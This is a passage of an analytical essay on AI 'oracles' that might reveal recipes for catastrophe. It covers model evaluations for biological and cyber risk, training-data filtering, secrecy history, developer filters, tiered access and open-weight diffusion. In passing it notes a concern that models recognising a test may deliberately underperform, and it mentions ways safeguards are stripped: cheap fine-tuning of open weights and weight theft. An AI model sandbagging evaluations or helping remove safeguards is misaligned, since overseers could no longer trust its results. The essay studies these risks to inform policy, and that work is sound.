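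Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did not reach CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model to produce research reports within 16 hours. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages and another 16 on one about rare earths. Of the 32, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If a working day is eight hours, Mythos 5.2 made the teams about seven and a half times as fast.

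These figures are estimates and opinions, not results from a comparison with teams that worked without the model. The reports themselves were less impressive, and none scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant, and it overestimated how original small variations on existing work were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and doing computational analysis, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. That kind of judgment was much of what the weapons designers described by MacKenzie and Spinardi had spent years acquiring.

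Mowshowitz agrees that the model should not count as CB-2, but wants to know what score would have changed the decision and doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. MCNAIR examined the same decision for Mythos 5.1 in its *Review of the CB Risk Determination* and urged Anthropic to run more evaluations with people and commission independent risk assessments. The most recent automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of was from May 2026, several models earlier.

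*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", its highest level, for cybersecurity, but one level lower, "High", for biology and chemistry. We would expect this difference if a good answer is more useful for a software attack, which requires only a computer, than for a physical weapon. However, the two scales measure different things, so the ratings don't prove that software attacks are easier.

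The research group SecureBio tested the same model independently. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61 per cent on a test of practical virology knowledge, on which experts average 21.6 per cent. GPT-6.2 scored about three percentage points higher than the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, but did worse than earlier models on some other biology tests. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in the model's biological abilities.

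OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also includes tests of abilities closer to an oracle's. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, in which the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The Livermore physicists got this kind of help from the laboratory's experts, and a model that was reliably good at it could save an attacker many failed attempts.

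In another test, the model had to plan and carry out several weeks of genetic work on three harmless organisms in a simulated advanced laboratory, without human guidance. A model that could do the same with real machines would make a person's manual skill much less important, though the person would still need access to such a laboratory. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be cause for concern.

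In the most direct test of whether GPT-6.2 Astra could suggest new weapons, two leading pandemic experts put short, open-ended questions to a version without safeguards, as a non-specialist looking for dangerous ideas might. They concluded that the model was weak at suggesting such ideas and struggled to combine known biological concepts into new threats. OpenAI did not publish the details because they could draw attention to dangerous ideas.

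Mowshowitz worries that models which recognize a test may deliberately do badly on it, which would make a poor result less reassuring. The experts were also imitating a beginner when they chose their questions, which limits what they could learn. A trained biologist who wanted to do harm would ask more precise questions and recognize a promising answer among the bad ones.

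## Can the benefits of deep knowledge be had without the dangers?

If an oracle might give someone a recipe for ruin, the simplest precaution is never to build or consult one, but people would then go without all the other knowledge it could provide.

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is mainly a forecast of the benefits that would be lost. Amodei thinks powerful AI could let biologists make 50 to 100 years' progress in five to ten. By then he expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, and he thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95 per cent or more. He also describes a "dream scenario" in which the economies of poor countries grow by 20 per cent a year, which would make them about six times as large after ten years. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in such forecasts, but even a fraction of these gains would be enormous.

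Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If Amodei is right about cancer, each year's delay means about 9.5 million more deaths. A recipe for ruin that met Nielsen's threshold would kill at least 90 per cent of humanity, or about 7.4 billion people. Counting only these two kinds of death, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than about 1 in 800. Including other diseases would raise the reduction needed. A delay that only postponed the catastrophe would not lower the chance of it happening.

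AlphaFold has already benefited science. Measuring the structure of one protein in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2022, AlphaFold's makers had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for each measured structure it had learned from. Many of the best-selling drugs are proteins that people have partly designed. AI did not design today's versions, but Nielsen, who takes one for mild arthritis, expects AI to help design future ones.

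Some of the benefits would need little new science. Amodei attributes half of the growth in his dream scenario to better economic decisions and half to the spread of new technology. Many people in poor countries die of diseases that doctors elsewhere can already prevent. An AI system that helped deliver existing vaccines would save some of these people without discovering anything about viruses. Giving up an oracle's deepest answers would therefore probably set back cancer research more than efforts to reduce poverty.

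### Lions and lambs

*Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955) makes the best-known argument that we cannot keep the useful answers and refuse only the dangerous ones, as most people would prefer. Von Neumann wrote the essay for Fortune magazine while serving on the US Atomic Energy Commission. His own work was an example of the problem, since a computer he had created both played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb and improved scientists' understanding of the weather.

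The most detailed example in the essay is control of the climate. Von Neumann thought that people would learn to melt ice fields by spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over them, and perhaps to weaken hurricanes. Even the most constructive scheme would rest on knowledge that an army could use for "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined". He concluded that the more useful a technique could be, the more it could destabilize the world, because both effects come from the power it gives.

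He called banning only the most obnoxious technologies a "pseudosolution". The sciences depend on one another so much that, in the long run, only ending all technological progress would be enough. Useful and harmful techniques also lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". His evidence was military secrecy. Officials had worked hard to keep secret science apart from open science, and he thought they succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. He guessed that any division of a technology into useful and harmful subjects would break down within ten years. A few years of secrecy can be valuable in an arms race, but preventing a catastrophe requires a division that lasts.

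Von Neumann's timing was not always reliable. He thought that within a few decades energy might be free and people would probably be changing the climate on purpose. His estimate of how long secrecy would last fits the atomic bomb well, since the Soviet Union tested one four years after the United States did. But more than 70 years after the essay, far more countries have nuclear power than nuclear weapons. Governments failed to keep the knowledge secret, yet inspections and export controls have mostly kept civilian reactors from becoming a source of bombs. People can sometimes separate useful applications from harmful ones when using the knowledge requires a physical object that someone can inspect. This helps less against a recipe for ruin, which by definition needs nothing so scarce or conspicuous.

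### Turning the dial

Nielsen makes a similar argument about biology. When people learn how to improve a system, he argues, they can very often use the same knowledge to make it worse. Some gene therapies, for example, use an altered virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. To make them safe and effective, researchers have to understand how viruses spread, how they avoid the immune system and what makes them harmful. That understanding is neither good nor bad in itself, and somebody could use it to make a virus more dangerous.

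The 2022 experiment with toxic molecules was almost literally a turn of the dial. In simplified form, software for designing drugs gives each molecule x a score

S(x) = B(x) − λT(x)

where B(x) is the benefit it predicts, T(x) is the toxicity it predicts, and λ is the weight it gives to toxicity. When λ is positive, the software looks for safe medicines. When λ is negative, it looks for poisons. A company could prevent the second use by deleting T(x), but then the software could no longer steer away from poisons.

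This argument is strong wherever the good use requires people to predict the harm. But many dials are fairly harmless at both ends. Engineers who learn what makes concrete strong also learn what makes it weak, and weak concrete does not threaten civilization. The argument leads to a recipe for ruin only if the bad end of the dial is catastrophic and easy to reach, which depends on the particular technology rather than on knowledge in general.

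Nielsen concedes that the argument does not directly fit nuclear weapons, which depend on a sudden change of behaviour. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits causes an average of k more to split. Starting with a thousand splitting atoms, practically none are left after 80 rounds if k is 0.9, but there are about two million if k is 1.1. The operators of a power station keep k very close to 1. Letting it rise could badly damage the reactor, but would not produce the explosion of an atomic bomb, which needs a different design and usually different material. Someone can therefore learn to control a reactor very well without learning how to build a bomb.

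He also accepts that we cannot work out by logic alone whether deeper understanding, which gives people more control over matter, will serve more good ends than bad ones. That depends on what our universe happens to be like. In his view, the good and bad uses of fundamental discoveries have so far been thoroughly mixed.

The record looks better than that if we measure it by lifespan, since people now live more than twice as long on average as they did in 1900. But this is an average, and the harm from a single discovery could outweigh the gain.

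### What quantum mechanics shows

Nielsen's main historical example is quantum mechanics. He argues that people could not have had its benefits without nuclear weapons, and asks whether they should have given up much of modern medicine and computing to avoid the bomb. Some people might say yes, but he doubts that most would.

Quantum mechanics describes both how electrons move through a crystal, which engineers had to understand to make transistors, and how atomic nuclei fuse, which weapons designers had to understand to make the hydrogen bomb. Nobody could have taught physicists the theory needed for transistors without also teaching them the theory needed for the bomb.

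The transistor and the hydrogen bomb share a scientific foundation, but no law of physics requires people who build one to build the other. Researchers at Bell Labs made the first transistor in 1947 without designing a weapon. The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb in 1952, after a separate and very expensive programme that several leading physicists had opposed.

In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom tells researchers not to work on biological weapons or on one method of separating isotopes, and to think twice before speeding up machines that make DNA. This advice is part of a broader policy called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. His advice relies on this gap between a theory and its applications, because it assumes that people can leave a dangerous application alone while they continue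 with the science around it.

An oracle would make this much harder. It took about 25 years to get from the basic equations of quantum mechanics to the hydrogen bomb. The work required many skilled people, who could have refused, and a government willing to pay for it. An oracle that fully understood the equations could supply the missing steps to one person who asked. So Nielsen's claim is too strong about twentieth-century physics, but it may be right about an oracle.

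### Leaving knowledge out

A developer might try to build an oracle that knows a great deal but has never learned the dangerous parts. AI models learn from data such as text or DNA sequences, and a developer can filter out some of it before training. Filtering aims to prevent the model from learning the answer to a dangerous question, which a model trained only to refuse may still know.

The Arc Institute took this approach with its DNA model, Evo 2. It trained the model on sequences from roughly 128,000 genomes but left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals, plants and fungi). Nielsen reports that the model rates real human viruses as biologically implausible and does extremely badly when asked to write one.

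Removing the data did leave a gap, but the data was also valuable. Gene therapy needs viruses that can enter human cells and escape the immune system, so a company that wants to design better treatments has a strong commercial reason to put the data back.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on language models in much more detail. As a stand-in for knowledge of actual weapons, they tried to remove knowledge of related but harmless biology, which an existing test measured.

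The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. About 92 per cent of the documents passed and needed no further check. The second stage used a small AI model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, to choose which flagged documents to remove. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the main model.

The researchers also tried a stronger filter, which skipped the second stage and removed everything the first had flagged, or 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training data. This filter is imprecise. It removed about 84 documents in every 1,000, so if one in 1,000 was truly hazardous, at least 83 of those removed were harmless.

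They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. On the harder form of the test, in which a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The gap in the filtered models' knowledge also resisted up to 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

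This is good evidence that a model can have a lasting gap in its factual knowledge, but weaker evidence about how the gap affects its other abilities. The models were small, and the tests of those abilities covered school and university subjects, common sense and reading. Such tests might not show that a filtered model had become worse at designing a vaccine, for example, and the researchers warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

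The filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the right summary. An AI system that can search the web could fill some of its own gaps this way, although the person using it could have searched too.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology. They had another AI system rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then added the rewritten documents to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better on the test.

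### Facts and skills

Filtering has been less effective against computer hacking. When the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had reduced the model's hacking ability (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, after which it would no longer be able to control who used them.

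Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the score still rose by 48 points, and the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement.

One possible reason is that the filtering came too late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in the later stages of training. Removing data from those stages would not erase what the base had already learned.

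A deeper reason may be that hacking is largely a programming skill. Moonshot wanted the model to rival the best American systems at writing code, and finding and fixing a bug takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting one. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts found in a small share of documents. It seems to work poorly against general tendencies, such as a readiness to write abusive text. Models also learn programming from a vast number of ordinary documents, so a developer could hardly remove the hacking knowledge without making the model worse at programming.

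### Why gaps may not last

A system that reasons well may work out things it was never taught. Suppose a developer deletes every mention of purple roses from the training data of the prankster's oracle. The oracle has still learned which dyes are purple and how petals absorb them, so it can work out how to make roses purple.

To stop the oracle from deriving the method, the developer would have to delete enough knowledge about dyes or petals that the method no longer followed, then do the same for every other route to it. If A and B together imply C, deleting C does little to stop a good reasoner who still knows A and B. Each deletion would also make the oracle less useful to honest florists and dyers. Deleting more fundamental knowledge would remove more of the useful conclusions along with the dangerous one.

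A simple version of this happened in 2022, when the drug-design software generated known chemical weapons that were not in its training data. The experiments by O'Brien and colleagues cannot show how much a far more capable system could work out beyond its training data, because their models were too small to reason well.

Gaps left by filtering should last longest when the missing facts can only be learned by observation, such as how a particular virus behaves in the human body. An AI system can deduce much more in mathematics, as the attack on HAWK showed, so filtering is likely to give better protection in biology than in cryptography.

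Gaps in an open-weight model's knowledge offer even less protection, because anyone who downloads the model can train it on what its makers left out.

Even a perfect filter would affect only the developers who chose to use it. Nielsen expects armed forces, many open-source groups and idealists who value the truth for its own sake to reject a system with gaps. He also thinks they have the easier task, because "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal and a system's success can be tested against nature. A developer who wants safe gaps has to decide where they should be, persuade others to agree, and revise the decision as science advances.

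### Oracles for a single field

A developer could also build an oracle that covers only one subject, so that it would never contain most of the knowledge the developer would otherwise have to filter out. AlphaFold comes close to this. It cannot provide instructions for running a laboratory or for using a protein once someone has made it.

However, a narrow oracle is not always safe. A system that could only predict whether a molecule was poisonous would still give a poisoner the T(x) in the formula above. An oracle for astronomy could contain far more knowledge and pose almost no danger to anyone.

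It can also be hard to tell in advance which fields are harmless. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a military use for number theory or relativity, and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. The atomic bomb followed five years later, and armies now protect their messages with ciphers based on number theory.

People could also consult several narrow oracles and combine the answers. Nielsen calls it "dysergy" when discoveries that are only moderately worrying alone become much worse together, as happened in the history of nuclear weapons. A developer who tested each oracle separately would not have tested any combinations of fields. Ten single-field oracles would cover 45 pairs of fields, and a hundred would cover 4,950.

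Single-field oracles would be most useful for problems that people can define precisely beforehand, such as finding the shape of a protein or a better material for a battery. They would probably contribute less to the medical progress that Amodei forecasts. He attributes much of past progress in biology to a few broadly useful tools, such as CRISPR and cheap DNA sequencing. Researchers can apply these tools to almost any living thing, which makes them both valuable and hard to confine to good uses.

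## Can access to the answers be controlled?

Even a complete recipe for ruin does no harm until someone willing to use it obtains it. Scientists and governments tried to keep dangerous knowledge from such people long before AI systems could provide it. They usually delayed its spread, but seldom for as long as they wanted.

### Secrecy before AI

In real life, Leo Szilard tried much of what Bostrom imagines him doing in the world of easy nukes. When he heard in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he realized that a chain reaction might be possible if each split released spare neutrons that could split other atoms. He asked physicists in the United States and France not to publish their measurements of these neutrons. Enrico Fermi's group in New York reluctantly held back its results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, partly because the American press had already reported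 related work, and published in March and April, ending Szilard's first attempt after about two months. Within days of the second French paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about a possible new explosive.

Szilard had more success in 1940, after war had begun in Europe. He persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it a good material for a reactor. The physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to hold back other papers on uranium, and one that arrived that May did not appear until 1946. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got a misleading result, probably because their sample was impure, and chose to rely on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much Fermi's result would have helped them, since some German scientists suspected the impurity and the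 army thought pure graphite too expensive.

The voluntary ban kept details out of the journals for about five years, but an attentive reader could infer the project's existence from the silence in less than two. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.

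In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen who had never seen a government document. American scientists came up with the main idea behind the hydrogen bomb in 1951, and it stayed out of public print for 28 years. But other governments' scientists found it for themselves. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of this type in 1955, Britain in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968.

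In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, worked out the basic idea behind the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. The Progressive, a small political magazine, was about to publish his article when a court blocked it in March. The government dropped the case in September, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur that covered much of the same ground. The case delayed the article by about six months, but by suing, the government publicly confirmed that Morland was largely right. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, which takes far more than knowing the basic idea.

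Biologists faced a similar decision in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December, a US government advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. This was difficult partly because nobody had a working system for giving the missing details only to the scientists who needed them. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. Flu researchers also agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

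The most recent attempt at control concerns mirror bacteria, and it began before anyone had made them. Many of the molecules of life could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things mostly use only one. Mirror bacteria would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Some scientists think that immune systems would fail to recognize them, and that they could spread unchecked and drive many species to extinction. In December 2024, 38 scientists described the danger in *Science* and called for work towards making them to stop. Nielsen notes that many of the scientists who had been working on basic elements of mirror life publicly gave up that work.

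It is too early to know whether the scientists have delayed mirror bacteria, which they thought were at least ten years away. Their situation was also unusually favourable, because few laboratories were involved and the scientists gave up little of practical value. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell.

An AI company can withhold its own model's answers without asking anyone, whereas Szilard had to persuade every rival who might make the same discovery. But he was dealing with a few dozen physicists, many of whom he knew. A company has to judge millions of questions from strangers, usually within seconds.

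### How developers limit answers

The most basic method is to train the model to refuse. After a model has learned from vast amounts of text, its developer trains it further on examples of how to respond, including how to decline certain requests. Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay had little protection of this kind, and people easily got it to produce abuse. Nielsen says people can still get terrible things out of ChatGPT and Claude, but have to work harder.

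Developers can also add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what a user asks and what the main model writes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company makes one. Staff write rules about which requests to allow, produce training examples based on those rules, train the classifier on them, and test it. They also leave a safety margin, so the classifier blocks some requests that are very probably harmless.

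A filter can only check the words of a request, and honest and dishonest people can use the same words. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure drop sharply. Anthropic points out that people who want to do harm can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

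A developer can therefore also consider who is asking. Under tiered access, it vets people or organizations and gives those it trusts answers that the general public cannot get. In the treasure game of Mattsson and colleagues, an oracle that could recognize the defender could answer only her.

People sometimes defeat these safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that one bypass prompted the US government to impose export controls.

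### The same model with and without safeguards

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organizations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes.

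Fable's filters block high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, and most biology research. When a request is blocked, a weaker model answers instead. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 takes over for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. Some business customers who have not gone through the cybersecurity programme can also use Mythos indirectly, through a product that scans their code for flaws. They benefit from one of its dangerous skills but cannot ask it whatever they like.

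Anthropic first gave this class of model to only a handful of organizations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. The first public version, Fable 5, followed less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Its filters blocked almost all questions about biology, because Anthropic's tests suggested that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find anywhere else. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

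The filters have since become narrower. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for biology, which in its tests cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Pogorelec reports that in early tests Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests and 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 blocked biology requests as often as Fable 5 did after the August change, then Fable 5.2 blocks about 9 per cent (0.15 × 0.6) as many as Fable 5 originally did.

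Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. The drop in blocked requests cannot confirm this, because blocks would fall whether the filter had stopped blocking harmless requests or had started missing dangerous ones.

### What the limits cost researchers

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 launched in June, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average includes everyone who uses the model for other subjects, so it is a poor measure of the burden on biologists. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task. After Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards in August, one observer suggested that they were still too strict.

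The August change helped doctors, patients and students more than researchers. Fable still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists could not yet use it for research or drug development. Academic laboratories can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but Anthropic says biologists and chemists are still limited to the weaker Opus models unless they are admitted to an access programme it is setting up with the US government. That programme has enrolled its first participants.

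Nobody has published a measurement of how much research this has delayed. Going by the graders' estimates in the 16-hour exercise that Mowshowitz quoted, a biologist with only Opus 5.5 would get a little more than half as much done as one with Mythos 5.2, at least on research reports.

Filters make so many mistakes partly because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose that 10 out of a million biology questions come from people who want to do harm, and that a filter catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others. It would block about 10,000 harmless questions to stop about 10 dangerous ones. A looser filter might block only 1,000 harmless questions but catch only 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, letting ten times as many through. The choice between them depends on how much harm one missed question could do and on who has the authority to decide.

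### Why Nielsen thinks control is unstable

Nielsen expects limits like these to fail in the long run, even if they work well on individual systems. His objection to gaps in training data also applies here, because the truth is a clear target, while people have to keep agreeing on which truths to withhold. He quotes Elon Musk's call for a "TruthGPT" that tries to understand the nature of the universe. Nielsen thinks many companies, as well as armed forces, will have seemingly compelling reasons to build versions with fewer limits or none.

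The requirement also applies to every system anyone ever builds. Nielsen compares this to a village that eats nothing but one soup, made by many different cooks. The soup has 123 ingredients and is deadly if the cook gets any one of them wrong by more than 1 per cent. A cook who measured each ingredient correctly 99 per cent of the time would make a safe soup only about 29 per cent of the time (0.99^123).

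He argues that nuclear weapons are easier to control because they need expensive factories and fissile material, whereas AI systems consist mostly of ideas, which spread. If one company learned how to make a perfectly safe superintelligence, others could use what it had learned to make an unsafe one, through incompetence or because they disagreed about what "safe" means. Safety work can even hasten this, because customers, investors and governments are more willing to pay for a system that behaves well.

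Removing a model's limits can also be cheap. Nielsen cites research led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose group spent a few hundred dollars to make an existing open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) far more helpful with dangerous biology. The group concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would give more people the ability to acquire biological weapons, however well the developer had protected the models.

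The argument shows that universal control is very hard, but it may not be necessary. Systems too weak to find or explain a recipe for ruin don't need limits to keep them from revealing one, and only a few developers have the most capable systems at any given time. Limits that rest on consensus may also hold. Governments have mostly kept the treaties against chemical weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons for decades, and those rest on consensus too, although they cover materials and factories that inspectors can visit.

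Moonshot, a developer outside the leading American companies, tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but with only a modest effect. This supports Nielsen's doubt that such limits work well, but gives less support to the doubt that other developers will try them.

### How far behind are the followers?

If open-weight models soon match the leading systems, a company that restricts its own model protects the public only briefly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

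Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on how long a task each kind of model can complete. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests to estimate the gap for an earlier period, and found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on a public test's questions, or on similar ones, so the private tests probably better measure what a model can do with an unfamiliar problem.

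General scores may also understate how far open-weight models lag in the subjects that matter most here. Mozilla notes that the index it uses scores Fable 5 as customers receive it, including answers from weaker models. When Fable's filters block a question, the index is comparing open-weight models with the weaker substitute. Their lag behind Mythos on the same question could be much longer. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for dangerous biology alone.

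Followers can also shorten the gap by distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of doing this on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In Reuters's November article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as much as they have. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Fable's filters make it harder to distil the model's knowledge of virology directly, because a company cannot train on answers it never receives. The filters do much less to stop a company from distilling the model's general ability to reason, which might let the copy work out some of the missing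 knowledge.

Theft could remove the lag. A model's weights are a computer file that can be stolen. The filters that distinguish Fable from Mythos are separate programs, so somebody who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos. The only remaining safeguard would be the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week the weights were on the public internet. Anthropic's vetted customers pose less of this risk because they send questions to the company's computers and never receive the weights.

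Access would become harder to control as the cost of building a dangerous system fell. Nielsen wrote in 2023 that small open-source groups with modest budgets could already do better than GPT-3, which had taken a large team and a great deal of money a few years earlier. Suppose a dangerous level of ability costs $1 billion to reach today, and that the cost falls by two-thirds every year. It would be about $4 million after five years and about $17,000 after ten. A government that wanted to limit such systems would have to deal with a handful of companies at first, and within ten years with anyone who could spend $17,000. So far the US government has not tried to stop the spread of open weights by law, and Mozilla reports that it debated a ban in 2026 and declined it.

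### What a delay is worth

A lead of a few months can still be valuable if people use it. In software, defenders can use the strongest model to find and repair flaws before attackers have a model as good. Pogorelec quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, who says the company worked with Anthropic all year to protect its Firefox browser, and each round left fewer and subtler flaws to find. However, Mythos 5.2 found flaws at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1. The earlier models had missed many flaws, and engineers who relied on them might have missed those flaws too.

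Protection against a disease usually takes longer. Suppose that a dangerous answer becomes public today, that it carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and that people will have a complete defence in ten years. The chance of a catastrophe before then is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent. If a developer keeps the answer from the public for four months, the chance falls only to about 9.3 per cent. A delay of five years would cut it to 4.9 per cent.

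Delay works only if the defence is ready by a certain date. If people start working on the defence only when the danger becomes public, the delay just postpones the ten dangerous years. Szilard's secrecy was useful because the Allies worked as fast as they could while it lasted. The pause in flu research gave governments a year to write rules, but the details that had worried the board were in print well before the pause ended.

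Nielsen says he is torn about work on limits, because it may be the only way to build safe systems but also speeds up the spread of dangerous ones.

### A thousand users or a billion

The value of controlling access depends heavily on how many people have it. Suppose each of N users has the same small chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance that none of them does so is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

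1 − (1 − p)^N

The table below shows the result for different numbers of users if p is one in a million. In the rows with controls, p falls by the share of attempts the controls stop.

| Users | Attempts that controls stop | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 0.1% |
| 1 million | None | 63% |
| 1 billion | None | Almost 100% |
| 1 billion | 99.9% | 63% |
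| 1 billion | 99.9999% | 0.1% |

Nobody knows the real value of p, and it would be zero if no recipe for ruin existed. But the table shows why a filter that stops nearly every attempt may not be enough for a product with a billion users. If p were one in a million, a billion users would make about 1,000 attempts a year, and a filter that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would let one through on average. To keep the risk from a billion users as low as the risk from a thousand users with no filter, the filter could let through only one attempt in a million.

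This is the best argument for tiered access. If a developer gives the most dangerous abilities only to a thousand vetted people, the risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year, even without a filter. That still adds up to about 9.5 per cent over a century.

### How long would a civilization last?

The physician John Sotos developed the same idea into a model of how long technological civilizations survive, in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. He wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of any others. In his model, E is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilization, and P is the chance that any one of them will do it in a given year. The chance that civilization survives for y years is then

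C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

When P is small, the median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P) years. Sotos put E at about 2 when he wrote, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. With E at 2, civilization has an even chance of lasting 1,000 years only if each leader's yearly chance of ending it is no more than about 1 in 2,900.

Sotos feared that biotechnology could raise E enormously. To estimate how many people might be able to use a new and dangerous genetic technique, he counted the people who had published papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. If E reached only 10,000 and P was one in ten million, the median survival time would be about 700 years, but there would be a 1 per cent chance of disaster within the first ten years. Sotos suggested comparing those ten years with the time it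 takes to develop a defence.

If all 180,000 had the ability, the median would fall to about 39 years. An oracle that could coach beginners would extend the ability to people who had never published a paper, and if a million people had it, the median would be about seven years. Growth in E also shortens the median. If E rises by 2 per cent a year, the median of 700 years in the earlier example drops to about 135.

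These figures are not forecasts, because nobody has measured P, and having published papers on genetics is very different from being able to end civilization. The model also assumes that the technology never fails and that its first use ends civilization. An earlier model by Joshua Cooper shows how much this matters. Cooper gave each of ten billion people the same one-in-ten-million yearly chance of releasing a disease, but each disease killed about half the population. He found that humanity would last about 8,000 years on average before fewer than 4,000 people were left. With the same population and yearly chance, Sotos's formula gives a median survival time of about six hours.

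The two men were measuring different things. Cooper's model implies about 1,000 attacks in the first year if the population stays the same size, so the population would presumably collapse almost at once. A much smaller population has fewer attackers and can last a long time, but few people would call it a civilization.

### Do users act independently?

Both the table and Sotos's formula treat each person's decision as independent. But people live under the same physics, see the same news and often use the same AI system, which can change the answer completely even if the average value of p stays at one in a million.

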